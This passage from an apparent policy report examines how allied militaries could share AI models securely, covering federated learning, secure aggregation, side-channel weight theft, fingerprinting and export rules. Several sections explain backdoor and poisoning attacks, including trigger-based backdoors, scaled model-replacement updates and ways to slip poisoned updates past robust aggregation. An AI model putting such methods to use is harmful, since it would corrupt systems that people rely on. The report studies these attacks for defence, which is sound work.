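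Concern that a model's weights could leak training data can end a project even if nobody has attacked it. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the weights might expose patient information, and the project was not extended. A defence ministry's security office could easily reach the same conclusion about weights trained on submarine recordings.

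### Hiding individual updates with secure aggregation

The server needs only the total of the updates, so the partners can hide their individual updates from it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016). Each pair of partners agrees on a secret random number. One partner adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the total.

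| Partner | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +30 (with B), +12 (with C) | 46 |
| B | 7 | −30 (with A), +50 (with C) | 27 |
| C | 1 | −12 (with A), −50 (with B) | −61 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct total but no other information about any partner's update. Real systems choose masks from a fixed range and let the sums wrap round, as in secure multi-party computation, so that a masked number reveals nothing about the true one. The extra arithmetic is only addition, so the method needs far less computation than running the whole model under encryption. If a partner drops out after agreeing its masks, the masks no longer cancel. The partners therefore split the secrets used to generate the masks into shares beforehand, so that the remaining partners can rebuild any missing secrets.

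Secure aggregation was designed for thousands of mobile phones and gives less protection to a small group. With two partners, either can subtract its own update from the total and read the other's. With three, any two can work together to read the third's. This would be awkward for AUKUS, which has three members. Small groups are also common outside defence. The simulated hospital projects in *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) have two, three or four members.

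### Poisoned data from a weak partner

An intruder at a weak partner may prefer to corrupt the shared model rather than steal it. Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* argued that alliances are particularly vulnerable to data poisoning because they train shared systems on data from several states, so one state's bad data can affect the whole alliance. He pointed to an experiment in which researchers used poisoned data to make a model read stop signs as speed-limit signs. A military model poisoned in the same way might miss targets or mistake civilian buildings for military ones. He wrote that even if the allies noticed in time, they might have to put a great deal of labour into cleaning the data or go back to analysing images by hand.

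Lin-Greenberg was discussing shared data. When partners pool recordings, someone can at least listen to them and check the labels. Under federated learning, a weak partner's poisoned recordings stay with that partner, and the others see only its model updates, which consist of millions of numbers. Federated learning best protects honest partners' data, but it also prevents partners from inspecting a dishonest partner's data.

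Ordinary quality checks were not built to catch this. Verma and colleagues suggested that a partner is better off accepting an ally's data whenever the number of correct examples goes up:

*Qₙ*(1 − *νₙ*) > *Qₒ*(1 − *νₒ*)

Here *Qₒ* and *Qₙ* are the numbers of examples before and after sharing, and *νₒ* and *νₙ* are the proportions that are wrong. Suppose a navy has 10,000 recordings, 2% of them mislabelled, and an ally offers 3,000 more. If an intruder has poisoned 250 of the new ones, the number of correct examples still rises from 9,800 to 12,550, and under the rule the navy should still accept them. The rule assumes that errors are random, but poisoned examples all push the model towards the same mistake.

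An intruder can plant a backdoor, a mistake the model makes only when a particular trigger appears. For example, an intruder might add a faint pattern of tones to 250 submarine recordings and relabel them as trawlers. The trained model would do well in tests without those tones, but a submarine carrying a device that made them might pass as a trawler. For the submarine's owner, this could be easier than searching a stolen model for weaknesses, because the owner chooses the trigger in advance and can pick one that a submarine can produce. A digital signature on the finished model does not help, because the backdoor is already in the file when the model's owner signs it.

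### How little poison is enough

A small partner's data could corrupt a jointly trained language model even if the other partners supply far more clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included planted documents. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

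About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest's. An attacker apparently needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however much clean data is added.

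The figure of 250 documents cannot be assumed to apply to a sonar model. A classifier with 25 million weights is between 24 and 520 times smaller than these models, and it learns from labelled sounds. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to plant and an easy one to notice. A subtler backdoor that makes the classifier mistake one class of vessel for another might need more examples or fewer. Even so, a partner's small share of the data does not guarantee safety. A partner that supplies only 1% of an archive of 100,000 recordings still supplies 1,000 recordings, four times the number of documents in the experiment.

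### Backdoors planted through updates

Under federated learning, an attacker can alter a model update directly instead of tampering with the training data. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues demonstrated this in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). In one of their tests, the shared model learned to label cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds. In their method, called model replacement, the attacker trains a model with the backdoor, then scales up its update so that averaging it with the other participants' updates produces the model the attacker wants.

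In a simple example, five partners each send an update for one model weight, and the updates count equally in the average. The four honest partners send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which add up to 4.0. An intruder at the fifth partner wants the average to be 5.0, so the five updates have to total 25, and the intruder sends 21.

If the server weights partners by the amount of data they hold, the intruder can also overstate that amount. A partner with 1,000 of the project's 10,000 recordings has a weight of 10%. If it claims 90,000, its weight rises to 91%. The server cannot check the claim because it never receives the recordings. The project should therefore fix each partner's weight in advance.

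Valadi and colleagues cite a study by Shejwalkar and others, which found that several poisoning attacks did much less damage under realistic conditions than in the original papers. This is reassuring for companies that train on millions of phones, because an attacker is unlikely to control more than a tiny fraction of them. But in a five-member coalition, one compromised partner is 20% of the participants.

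### Averages that one partner cannot drag away

An update of 21 is easy to see among four updates of about 1, and combining the five by their median instead of their mean can keep it from distorting the result. The mean is 5.0, but the median, the middle value when the updates are put in order, is 1.0 and would stay the same even if the intruder sent 21,000.

Researchers call these methods robust aggregation. The table shows the results of applying the main methods to the same five updates, using the definitions in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026). The last column gives the smallest group in which each method protects against one attacker.

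| Rule | How it works | Result | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds the updates and divides by their number | 5.0 | None |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight separately | 1.0 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest value for each weight, then averages | 1.03 | 3 |
| Krum | Picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours | 1.0 | 5 |
| Bulyan | Selects updates with Krum, then trims and averages them | Too few partners | 7 |

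Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, of which there are two here. An update of 1.0 is at distance 0 from the other 1.0 and 0.1 from another update, so it scores 0.01. The update of 21 scores about 796. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

AUKUS has only three members, too few for Krum to run. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) explains that Krum runs with four members but loses its mathematical guarantee. The paper tested groups of four and found that the median and the trimmed mean behaved almost identically, because with four values both average the middle two. Counting each air base as a separate participant would make the group look larger, but an intruder who controls a country's network could corrupt all of its bases at once.

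These rules also change how much influence each partner has. The ordinary average gives most of the influence to a navy that supplies most of the recordings, while a plain median counts every partner equally, however much data it has. Weighting the median by data restores the larger partners' influence, but a partner with more than half the data then sets every model weight alone. The median therefore gives no protection if the intruder is inside that partner.

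### Honest partners who look like attackers

A partner with unusual data sends unusual updates. Suppose four navies patrol deep ocean and a fifth patrols a shallow, noisy strait, where it alone encounters a certain type of small submarine. For a weight that helps to recognise this submarine, the deep-water navies send updates near 0 and the fifth sends 5. If the coalition combines the updates by taking their median, the result is about 0 and the shared model never learns to detect the submarine, even though the coalition may have invited the fifth navy because of its recordings.

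Tests broadly support this. According to *Spectral Sentinel* (2025), Krum performs significantly worse when participants' data differ, and a successor that filters out extreme updates still rejects legitimate ones. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports that Krum and the trimmed mean can both perform poorly under certain attacks. The rule it proposes caps the penalty for an update's distance from the others, so a very distant update no longer influences the result. This rule outperformed its competitors against several kinds of attack, including one that swaps labels, across varying degrees of difference in participants' data. Both papers promote new methods, so their criticism of older ones may be biased.

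*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) points out that Krum requires an upper limit on the number of attackers. A coalition cannot know how many of its members an enemy has broken into, but the truncated rule was about as accurate when set for the worst case as when set for the true number.

A careful intruder can send updates that stay within the range of honest ones. If four partners send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the median is 1.0. An intruder who also sends 1.2 raises it to 1.1, and no rule that looks for extreme values will flag the update. Over ten such rounds, the intruder could shift the weight by a total of 1.0. The intruder can cause a larger shift when the honest partners' updates differ more.

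### When the server cannot see the updates

Secure aggregation and robust aggregation conflict. The server in the masking example received 46, 27 and −61, and the median of those masked numbers is meaningless. The server can calculate the true total but cannot tell whether one partner contributed nearly all of it. Masking updates to protect members' recordings would therefore also hide an update of 21.

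Large networks can balance hiding individual updates against detecting tampering by masking updates within small groups and comparing the groups' totals. With 30 participants in six groups, one attacker corrupts only one of the six totals. Five partners are too few for this, because a group of one or two hides little or nothing of each member's update.

Partners could agree on a maximum size for each update and attach a cryptographic proof that the update is within the limit. With a limit of 1.5, the intruder who wanted an average of 5.0 could reach only 1.1. This makes a backdoor slower to plant but does not stop a patient intruder. Partners could also remove the masks only inside a confidential virtual machine, which compares the updates and releases nothing except the result. For a coalition of three to five members, this is probably the most practical choice, provided the machine is in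 a well-guarded building.

The server can also test the combined model on trusted recordings after every round and reject any round that lowers accuracy. Such tests catch crude sabotage, but they will miss a backdoor unless the test recordings contain the trigger.

If the partners later discover that one of them was compromised, they have to undo its contributions. They can identify which rounds to repeat without that partner if the server kept each partner's updates separately, but if it received only masked totals, they have to go back to the last version from before the break-in and retrain from there. The intruder at the Australian aerospace company went unnoticed for about four months. With one training round a week, a delay that long would mean discarding about 17 rounds.

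## Protecting and tracing copies on fielded equipment

Some copies of a model must be deployed where nobody can guard them, however the partners train it. Drones, aircraft and undersea vehicles must keep working when an enemy cuts their links, so they carry the weights on board. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that recognise landmarks such as crossroads, correct their position and decide whether to turn back or fly on through the jamming. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that onboard software now recognises targets at an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. Some of this equipment will crash or sink where an enemy can collect it.

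### What Ukraine learned from captured drones

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found that the Molniya drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small AI computers that sell for a few hundred dollars. *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the module in the Zaporizhzhia drone had no encryption. Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images the drone navigated by and see from the code what kinds of target its developers had trained it to attack. Other drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

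Neither this account nor Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions model weights. But these drones had no antenna for communicating with an operator, so the model must have been on board. If the model was unencrypted, the investigators could very probably have copied it.

Knowing the target types helps defenders decide what to disguise. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. No public evidence shows that this idea came from the captured code. With a copy of the model, though, defenders could photograph a tank under different arrangements of sheeting and check which ones hide it from the model.

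Defenders can learn from a drone's hardware alone which countermeasures are unlikely to work. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published its examination of another Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and select its own targets (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found none of the parts an operator would need to control it. Defenders could conclude from this that jamming a control link would achieve nothing. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) adds that the drone had a downward-facing laser sensor, possibly for matching the ground to a stored map. If so, jamming its satellite navigation might not stop it either.

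A captured model can also reveal its training data. *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems* (Addad, Blanchette and colleagues), a position paper from the defence company Thales, reports that a Thales team reconstructed confidential training data during a 2023 contest run by the French defence procurement agency. Thales sells protection against such attacks, but the result supports the earlier warning that weights can leak information about secret recordings.

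### Recovering weights from a working chip

Even if the stored files are encrypted, an enemy can try to work out the weights while the chip uses them, because the chip's power consumption and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. Suppose a chip multiplies each input by a secret weight, and its power use rises with the number of 1s in the binary result. An attacker feeds in 1, 3 and 5 and measures 2, 2 and 4 units of power. A weight of 5 would give 5, 15 and 25, which are 101, 1111 and 11001 in binary. These contain 2, 4 and 3 ones, which does not match the measurements. A weight of 3 would give 3, 9 and 15, or 11, 1001 and 1111 in binary, which contain 2, 2 and 4 ones and match the measurements.

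Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker records thousands or millions of runs and picks the weight value that best predicts the measurements. The attacker then uses that weight to work out the next one.

The layout of a network is easier to recover than its weights. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recovered the layout with a three-dollar sensor on a graphics processor's power cable. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes a similar attack on a Xilinx programmable chip, in which each type of layer leaves a recognisable pattern in the power trace.

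In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two Jetson modules. They had to open the device, place a probe over it and practise on an identical one, and they knew the network's architecture and inputs. On the Jetson Nano, they extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers after ten days of recording and a day or two of processing. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they extracted 316 from the first layer after a day of recording. The weights were random numbers, not those of a trained model.

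At Horvath and colleagues' rate of six minutes per weight, extracting 25 million weights would take one computer 285 years. The work divides easily, so 1,000 computers could in principle finish in under four months. Deeper layers are harder because, on the Orin Nano, each sum in those layers combines four weights, which raises the number of possibilities from 256 to about 4.3 billion. Horvath and colleagues thought full extraction was beyond their own computing resources but not beyond those of a state.

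Three of the same researchers later found larger obstacles. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with perfect measurements and counted the recordings needed to build a copy about as accurate as the original.

| Trained image classifier | Layers | Weights | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
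| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so ResNet-18's extra layers seem to cause most of the difficulty. Data become less varied as they pass through a trained network, which gives the attacker less to compare. In a test on another network with realistic noise added, the attack used 12 million recordings and recovered only 34% of the first layer's weights exactly and under 2% of the second's.

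The study did not test models whose weights are stored as whole numbers, which are common on small devices and may be easier to attack. Even a partial recovery of the weights helps a thief. In the noise-free tests, someone with the early layers needed less labelled data to train the rest and could design inputs that fooled the original model more often.

Simple processors leak more clearly. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one weight exactly from 171 recordings of an Arm Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, with a 99% success rate. They chose the inputs and had first made 50,000 practice recordings on the same board with known weights. The network had only 67 weights, so the experiment is far from an attack on a working sonar model.

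These studies suggest that an enemy with a captured drone would try almost every other attack before measuring its emissions. Designers can add shielding, shuffle the order of multiplications or mix random numbers into the calculation, although some of these measures slow the chip. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding such protection to Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip. Nvidia responded to the Jetson attack by recommending that physical access be prevented, which offers little protection once a drone has crashed.

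### Encryption and erasure

A better-protected drone stores its weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a part of the chip that ordinary software cannot read. At start-up, the chip checks that the software is approved, then decrypts the weights into memory. An enemy who removes the storage card cannot read the weights on it. If the Russian module had worked this way, investigators would probably have found it harder to recover the maps and code.

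Encryption does not stop an enemy from using a captured drone that still starts up. The enemy can let the chip decrypt the model, then show the camera pictures of decoys and record how the drone responds. The enemy can repeat these tests as often as it likes, without the query limits and logs that protect a hosted model. It can also freeze the memory or fit an interposer, as in the attacks on confidential computing.

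The encryption key may be easier to extract than the weights. In the simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, fewer than ten noise-free recordings were enough to recover a full key for AES, the standard cipher. A real chip would require more recordings, but a thief with the key can decrypt the entire file at once. Side-channel protection should therefore cover the decryption circuit first. If each drone has its own key, a thief who breaks one chip can't use its key to decrypt updates sent to other drones. However, if all the drones carry the same model, the thief can still get that model from the one chip.

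Erasure on tampering is meant to remove the key before an enemy can reach it. Sensors detect an opened case, a cut in a wire mesh around the circuit board or unusual cold, and the chip deletes the key. Wiping a 32-byte key is much faster than overwriting 50 megabytes of weights and makes the encrypted weights just as useless. Designers can keep the key in memory that needs constant power from a small battery, so the key also disappears when the battery dies.

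Tamper sensors cannot stop an enemy who knows how to avoid them, and a country that loses hundreds of identical drones gives its opponent many chances to learn how. Highly sensitive sensors also cause false alarms. If a hard landing or the cold of an Arctic night triggers them, the drone will erase its model when the crew needs it.

On a crewed aircraft, people can trigger the erasure. In April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. Its crew destroyed only some of the classified material on board. A switch that deleted the keys would have protected any encrypted files in seconds, but not paper documents or the equipment's design.

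### Keys that expire

A base can load a drone with a key that lets its model run only for a fixed period. Once the key expires, an enemy who has captured the drone can no longer experiment by running the model. If a drone with a 30-day key is equally likely to be captured on any day, the enemy has a working model for 15 days on average. A 24-hour key reduces that to 12 hours.

Keys that expire quickly suit drones that return to base every day. An undersea vehicle on a 60-day patrol needs a key that lasts the whole patrol plus a margin for delays, or it will lose its ability to classify sounds on the way home.

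The chip also needs a reliable clock. An enemy may be able to stop it by cutting the power, or set it back with a false satellite signal. If the key is stored only in memory that loses its contents without power, cutting the power destroys the key too, but so does an ordinary electrical fault in flight. Expiry does not protect weights that the enemy has already copied from memory. The country that issues renewals can ground an ally's equipment by withholding them, just as a host can switch off its service, so partners may insist on renewing their own keys.

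### Signed model files

Encryption hides the weights, while a digital signature reveals whether anyone has altered them. The developer calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key:

*s* = Sign(*h*(model file))

The equipment has the matching public key. Before it loads a model, it recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If an intruder at a ground station changes even one weight, the hash no longer matches and the equipment rejects the file. For equipment with no network connection, Addad and colleagues recommend signed updates on physical media. They also want several parties to approve a model before release.

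A signature does not prevent copying, nor does it protect against backdoors planted during training or an intruder who steals the private key. An intruder could also install an outdated but validly signed model whose weaknesses the enemy has studied. Equipment can block this by refusing any version number lower than its current one. If a new model is faulty, the developer then has to re-sign the old one under a higher number.

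### Smaller models for exposed equipment

The surest way to keep information from an enemy who captures a drone is to leave it out of the drone's model. A drone that hunts trucks does not need to recognise submarines, and its developers can omit the most secret recordings from its training data. A captured model then reveals less about what the allies can detect. Addad and colleagues propose the same technique for exports. The country of origin would let the supplier train an export version on only a subset of that country's data.

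A smaller model can still help an enemy rehearse against the full one, and Addad and colleagues warn that this is true even if the two have different architectures. A small model distilled from a laboratory's best one is likely to share its blind spots. Training the small model separately on other data should reduce the overlap, but it costs more. Reduced models also tend to perform worse, and crews who have gained several hundred metres of recognition range may not want to lose any of it.

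### Marking each holder's copy

No protection stops every leak, so the owner also needs a way to trace leaked copies. It can give each holder's copy a different mark, called a fingerprint, and record who received which. A watermark, by contrast, is usually the same in every copy and shows who owns the model.

If investigators recover a leaked file, they can look for tiny changes that the owner made to chosen weights to mark the model. If they can only query the model, the mark has to appear in its answers. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give particular responses to particular questions. They chose sensible responses that were slightly less likely than the model's usual ones, because teaching a model many absurd answers makes it worse at other tasks.

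This method added 24,576 fingerprints to a model with eight billion weights without a significant loss of performance, whereas earlier methods had managed a few hundred at most. After further training on a standard set of instructions, a model with 1,024 fingerprints kept 77% of them, compared with 9% for an older design under the same conditions. A model with 8,192 fingerprints kept more than 60%, leaving about 5,000 usable.

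Investigators therefore do not need every mark to match. Nasery and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance that an unrelated model produces more than *m* of *M* expected responses:

chance ≤ exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

Here *k* is the number of possible responses from which the owner randomly chose one for each fingerprint. If *k* = 3 and an investigator tests 100 fingerprints and finds 61, the chance of a false match is less than one in a million, provided that the owner kept the choices secret.

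The smallest language model in these tests had about a billion weights. The 25-million-weight classifier is 40 times smaller and would probably hold far fewer marks. A sonar classifier also has only a few possible answers. Its owner might create artificial sounds that one partner's copy labels "trawler" and another's labels "whale", then check that these marks do not affect how the copies label real recordings.

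A fingerprint of this kind is in effect a harmless backdoor. A partner that scans its copy for backdoors may find the fingerprint but cannot tell whether the owner or an enemy put it there. If the owner explains the fingerprint, the partner can remove it. Testing a suspected copy can also reveal the fingerprint to whoever is running that copy, so Nasery and colleagues recommend assuming that each fingerprint works only once.

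### When a thief has two copies

Someone with two copies can compare them and find many of the differences. If a marked weight is 0.501 in one copy and 0.499 in the other, a thief who averages the files gets 0.500, which removes the mark. In a defence project, the most likely attacker is an intruder who has broken into two partners' systems, rather than two allies working together. Researchers call both cases collusion.

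The remedy is to give some marks to several holders at once. Two copies that share a mark show no difference there, so the thief does not know to remove it, and the pattern of surviving marks points back to the source. Dan Boneh and James Shaw described codes of this kind in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1995), but their length grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Gábor Tardos reduced this to the square in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003) and showed that no code could do fundamentally better. His construction needs

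*m* = 100 *c*² ⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉

marks, where *c* is the number of colluders, *ε* is the chance of accusing a particular innocent holder, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a one-in-a-million chance, two colluders require 5,600 marks, three require 12,600 and five require 35,000.

Even if the owner spread each mark over 100 weights for reliability, 5,600 marks would use about 2% of a 25-million-weight model. But the proof assumes that thieves cannot alter a mark that is the same in all their copies. Retraining changes weights throughout the file, so a real model would need more marks or sturdier ones.

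Nasery and colleagues tested a simpler scheme with 2,048 copies, in which each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving each fingerprint. Three colluders pooled their copies and tried tactics such as giving the majority's answer or refusing to answer whenever the copies disagreed. With more than about 2,000 fingerprints in total, or roughly 500 per copy, the owner almost always identified at least one colluder.

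Refusing to answer when their copies disagree does not protect the three colluders from being traced. About 29 of the 2,048 fingerprints would be in all three copies by chance, so the copies would agree on those responses. An innocent holder's copy would contain about seven of those 29, whereas each colluder's copy would contain them all.

The scheme guarantees finding one colluder, but not the others. If an intruder has broken into two partners' networks, the allies may repair one and overlook the other. Nasery and colleagues also left attacks that combine collusion and retraining for future work, although a capable thief would probably use both.

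### Finding a leak, deterring one and proving fault

Fingerprints are most useful for finding a leak, because investigators can use a match to decide where to start looking. Separate fingerprints for each laboratory, contractor and aircraft narrow the search further than one per country. To check for a match, however, investigators need access to the leaked copy. Nasery and colleagues assume that whoever has the model offers it to the public, but a navy that steals a sonar model has good reason to keep it on a closed network. The allies might be able to test it if someone offered it for sale, as happened with the NATO documents from Portugal, or if they captured enemy equipment that ran it.

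Fingerprinting mainly deters insiders. An engineer who knows that the office's copy has a unique mark may think twice about selling it, and a contractor may guard its copy more carefully. A foreign intelligence service has much less to fear, since the mark identifies the ally whose copy was stolen. It might even choose which ally's copy to leak to cause a quarrel.

A fingerprint match identifies the leaked copy but not who stole it, so proving that an ally was at fault takes much more evidence. A copy made for an Australian aircraft could leak from an American base during maintenance or from a contractor's laptop. It could also be stolen by an intruder whom nobody could reasonably have stopped, even if the hacked partner followed every rule.

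The accused partner can also point out that the owner, who created the marks and may have kept duplicates of every copy, could have leaked the file. Depositing a sealed list of marks with a neutral body before delivery would show that nobody changed the list afterwards, but it would not answer that objection. To answer it, the neutral body would have to add the final marks itself and give each copy only to its intended holder.

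Harsh penalties for a match could also make security worse, because a partner that discovered an intruder would have a reason not to report it. The partners could instead agree to investigate any match jointly, and to penalise a holder only if it broke the agreed security rules or concealed a breach.

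## Deciding which partners receive the model

A fingerprint helps investigators after a leak, but withholding the weights from a partner prevents that partner from leaking them at all. However, the project may then lose the partner's recordings, and the excluded partner's government may build a rival model. Restriction is best treated as a security measure with continuing drawbacks, which the partners can estimate and compare with the risk it removes.

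### Four ways to release a model

Partners can all hold copies of the model, or they can divide into tiers and give the less trusted ones hosted access. They can also make more and less capable versions, or let one member run the model and send the others the findings. The choices compare as follows for the five holders in the earlier example, one of whom is badly defended, assuming an intruder cannot get from the weak partner's network into a strong one's.

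| Arrangement | Annual chance of losing the full model | What the weak partner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone holds a copy | 26% | Run, study and retrain the model without asking anyone |
| Four strong partners hold copies; the weak one has hosted access | 8% | Query the model while the link and the permission last |
| Four hold the full model; the weak one holds a reduced version | 8%, plus a 20% chance of losing the reduced version | Run a less capable model in the field |
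| One strong partner holds the only copy and sends out findings | 2% | Read reports |

Access to commercial AI is already tiered. Anthropic's Mythos models are so good at finding software flaws that the company gives them only to chosen organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 organisations that Anthropic had not named. American agencies and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access.

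Anthropic sells the same underlying model at two levels of capability, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen users' requests and block those that look dangerous. This works because Anthropic runs both models itself. A partner that held the model files could run the model without the classifiers, so any reduced version delivered to a partner must have less capable weights.

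A copy for one more partner is worthwhile if

*V* > *p* × Π(1 − *pⱼ*) × *L*

where *V* is what the copy is worth to the whole group each year, compared with the next best arrangement. The new holder's annual risk is *p*, the product covers the existing holders, and *L* is the cost of a theft. With four holders at 2% and the earlier loss of $500 million, a copy for the partner with a 20% risk adds $92 million a year in expected losses. A fifth partner as careful as the others would add only $9 million.

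The formula also shows why partners' tiers should depend on their security, not on how much they pay. Weapons programmes have usually ranked partners by financial contribution, as the F-35 programme roughly did. But a large contributor may still have a contractor whose network has had intruders on it for four months. Ranking individual sites is better still, since a country's national laboratory may be secure enough to receive a copy when its subcontractors are not.

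### The F-35's source code and mission data

Eight countries joined the United States in developing the F-35: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway. In November 2009 a programme official told Reuters that none of them would get the source code, the human-readable form of the aircraft's eight million lines of onboard software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eglin as Software Central?* noted that partners had asked for the code. The Pentagon was considering a facility at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to write software upgrades and distribute them to foreign operators.

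The compromise concerned the aircraft's mission data, the files that help it recognise what its sensors pick up. An air force that expects to meet a particular radar wants it correctly labelled in those files before its pilots fly near it. By late 2014 the programme had agreed to laboratories where partners could do this work themselves. Australia, Canada and Britain share one, and Jennings (2023) reported that its staff develop and test mission data files so that the three countries can quickly reprogramme their aircraft for their own missions. Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* (2024) announced that the laboratory, which is at Eglin, was becoming a squadron.

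The United States kept the code that controls how the F-35 works, while partners gained a say in what the aircraft recognises. The policy proved useful at least once, when Washington expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system and Turkey left without the source code.

The partners resented the arrangement for years, partly because the aircraft's logistics system sent data back to the United States, and some air forces thought it revealed too much about their operations. Insinna (2019) reported that two partners had threatened to quit. Norway and Italy set up a laboratory at Eglin to manage their mission data separately from the American military, and Italy worked on a filter to stop sensitive data from leaving. Australia also planned a stopgap. A contract to give partners control over their data was worth $26 million, a tiny sum for a programme of this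 size, so addressing the dispute seems to have cost less than leaving it unresolved would have.

Mistrust has persisted despite those fixes. Hunt (2025) wrote in *Access denied* that even leading partners such as Britain and Italy lacked full access to the code, and mentioned rumours of an American "kill switch". No public evidence shows that one exists. In *US Software Stranglehold Threatens F-35 Foreign Operations*, an openly hostile account, Defense-Aerospace complained that partners pay for laboratories in the United States where half the staff are American. A partner in that position controls its data files only as long as the United States cooperates.

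The F-35's division of labour is harder to copy with a trained model. Engineers can edit a mission data file without seeing the program that reads it, but the information in a sonar model about a submarine is spread through the same weights as everything else. The nearest equivalent to a mission data file is the small file of changes that some tuning methods produce. A partner's engineers could bring recordings to the supplier's laboratory, tune the model there, and take home an encrypted model adapted to their waters. They would have to trust the laboratory with the recordings, and Norway and Italy were reluctant to give that kind of trust.

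### The AUKUS licence exemption

American law already puts Britain and Australia in a top tier of partners. Exporters of military technology normally need a State Department licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Since September 2024, section 126.7 of those regulations has let most military equipment, software and technical data move between the United States, Britain and Australia without a licence.

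Both parties to a transfer have to qualify. An American company must have registered with the State Department's defence trade office. A British or Australian organisation has to become an "authorised user", which means its own government has vetted it and the State Department has accepted it. Exporters can then look up the organisation before sending anything. Australia changed its law in 2024 to match, creating new offences for passing controlled technology to foreigners, with exceptions for its two partners.

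Technology on the Excluded Technology List still needs a licence. The list covers items that the United States considers too sensitive to exempt or that other agreements restrict, including many missile components and naval nuclear propulsion. The exemption can cover secret material, but transfers must follow the three countries' rules for classified information.

The regulations cover defence articles, software and technical data, and the exemption has no separate category for model weights. The weights of a submarine-hunting model would very probably count as software or technical data for a military aircraft. If so, authorised users could transfer them to each other without a licence, unless one of the list's narrower entries applied. There appears to be no published ruling on a model like the P-8A's.

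Authorised users may receive technology, but that status is little indication of how well they would protect a particular file. A small firm may qualify and still be a poor choice to hold a copy. The exemption also applies only within the three countries. If the AUKUS partners wanted to give the model to Japan, the American contribution would need separate approval, and under originator control Britain and Australia would each also have to agree.

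### From weights to access

A different department, Commerce, sets export rules for civilian technology. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first American control on exporting model weights. The rule required a licence to export unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 friendly countries and territories could largely avoid this requirement. The 18 included Britain and Australia but not several NATO members, such as Poland and Portugal.

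The threshold was far too high to affect a small military classifier. The 25-million-weight network in earlier examples needs about eight billion operations to process an image, counting additions, and about three times as many per image in training. Training it on a million recordings, each used 100 times, would take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one 40-millionth of the threshold. Arms-export rules would have covered such a model anyway.

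According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. For about a year, the US had no working control aimed specifically at model weights.

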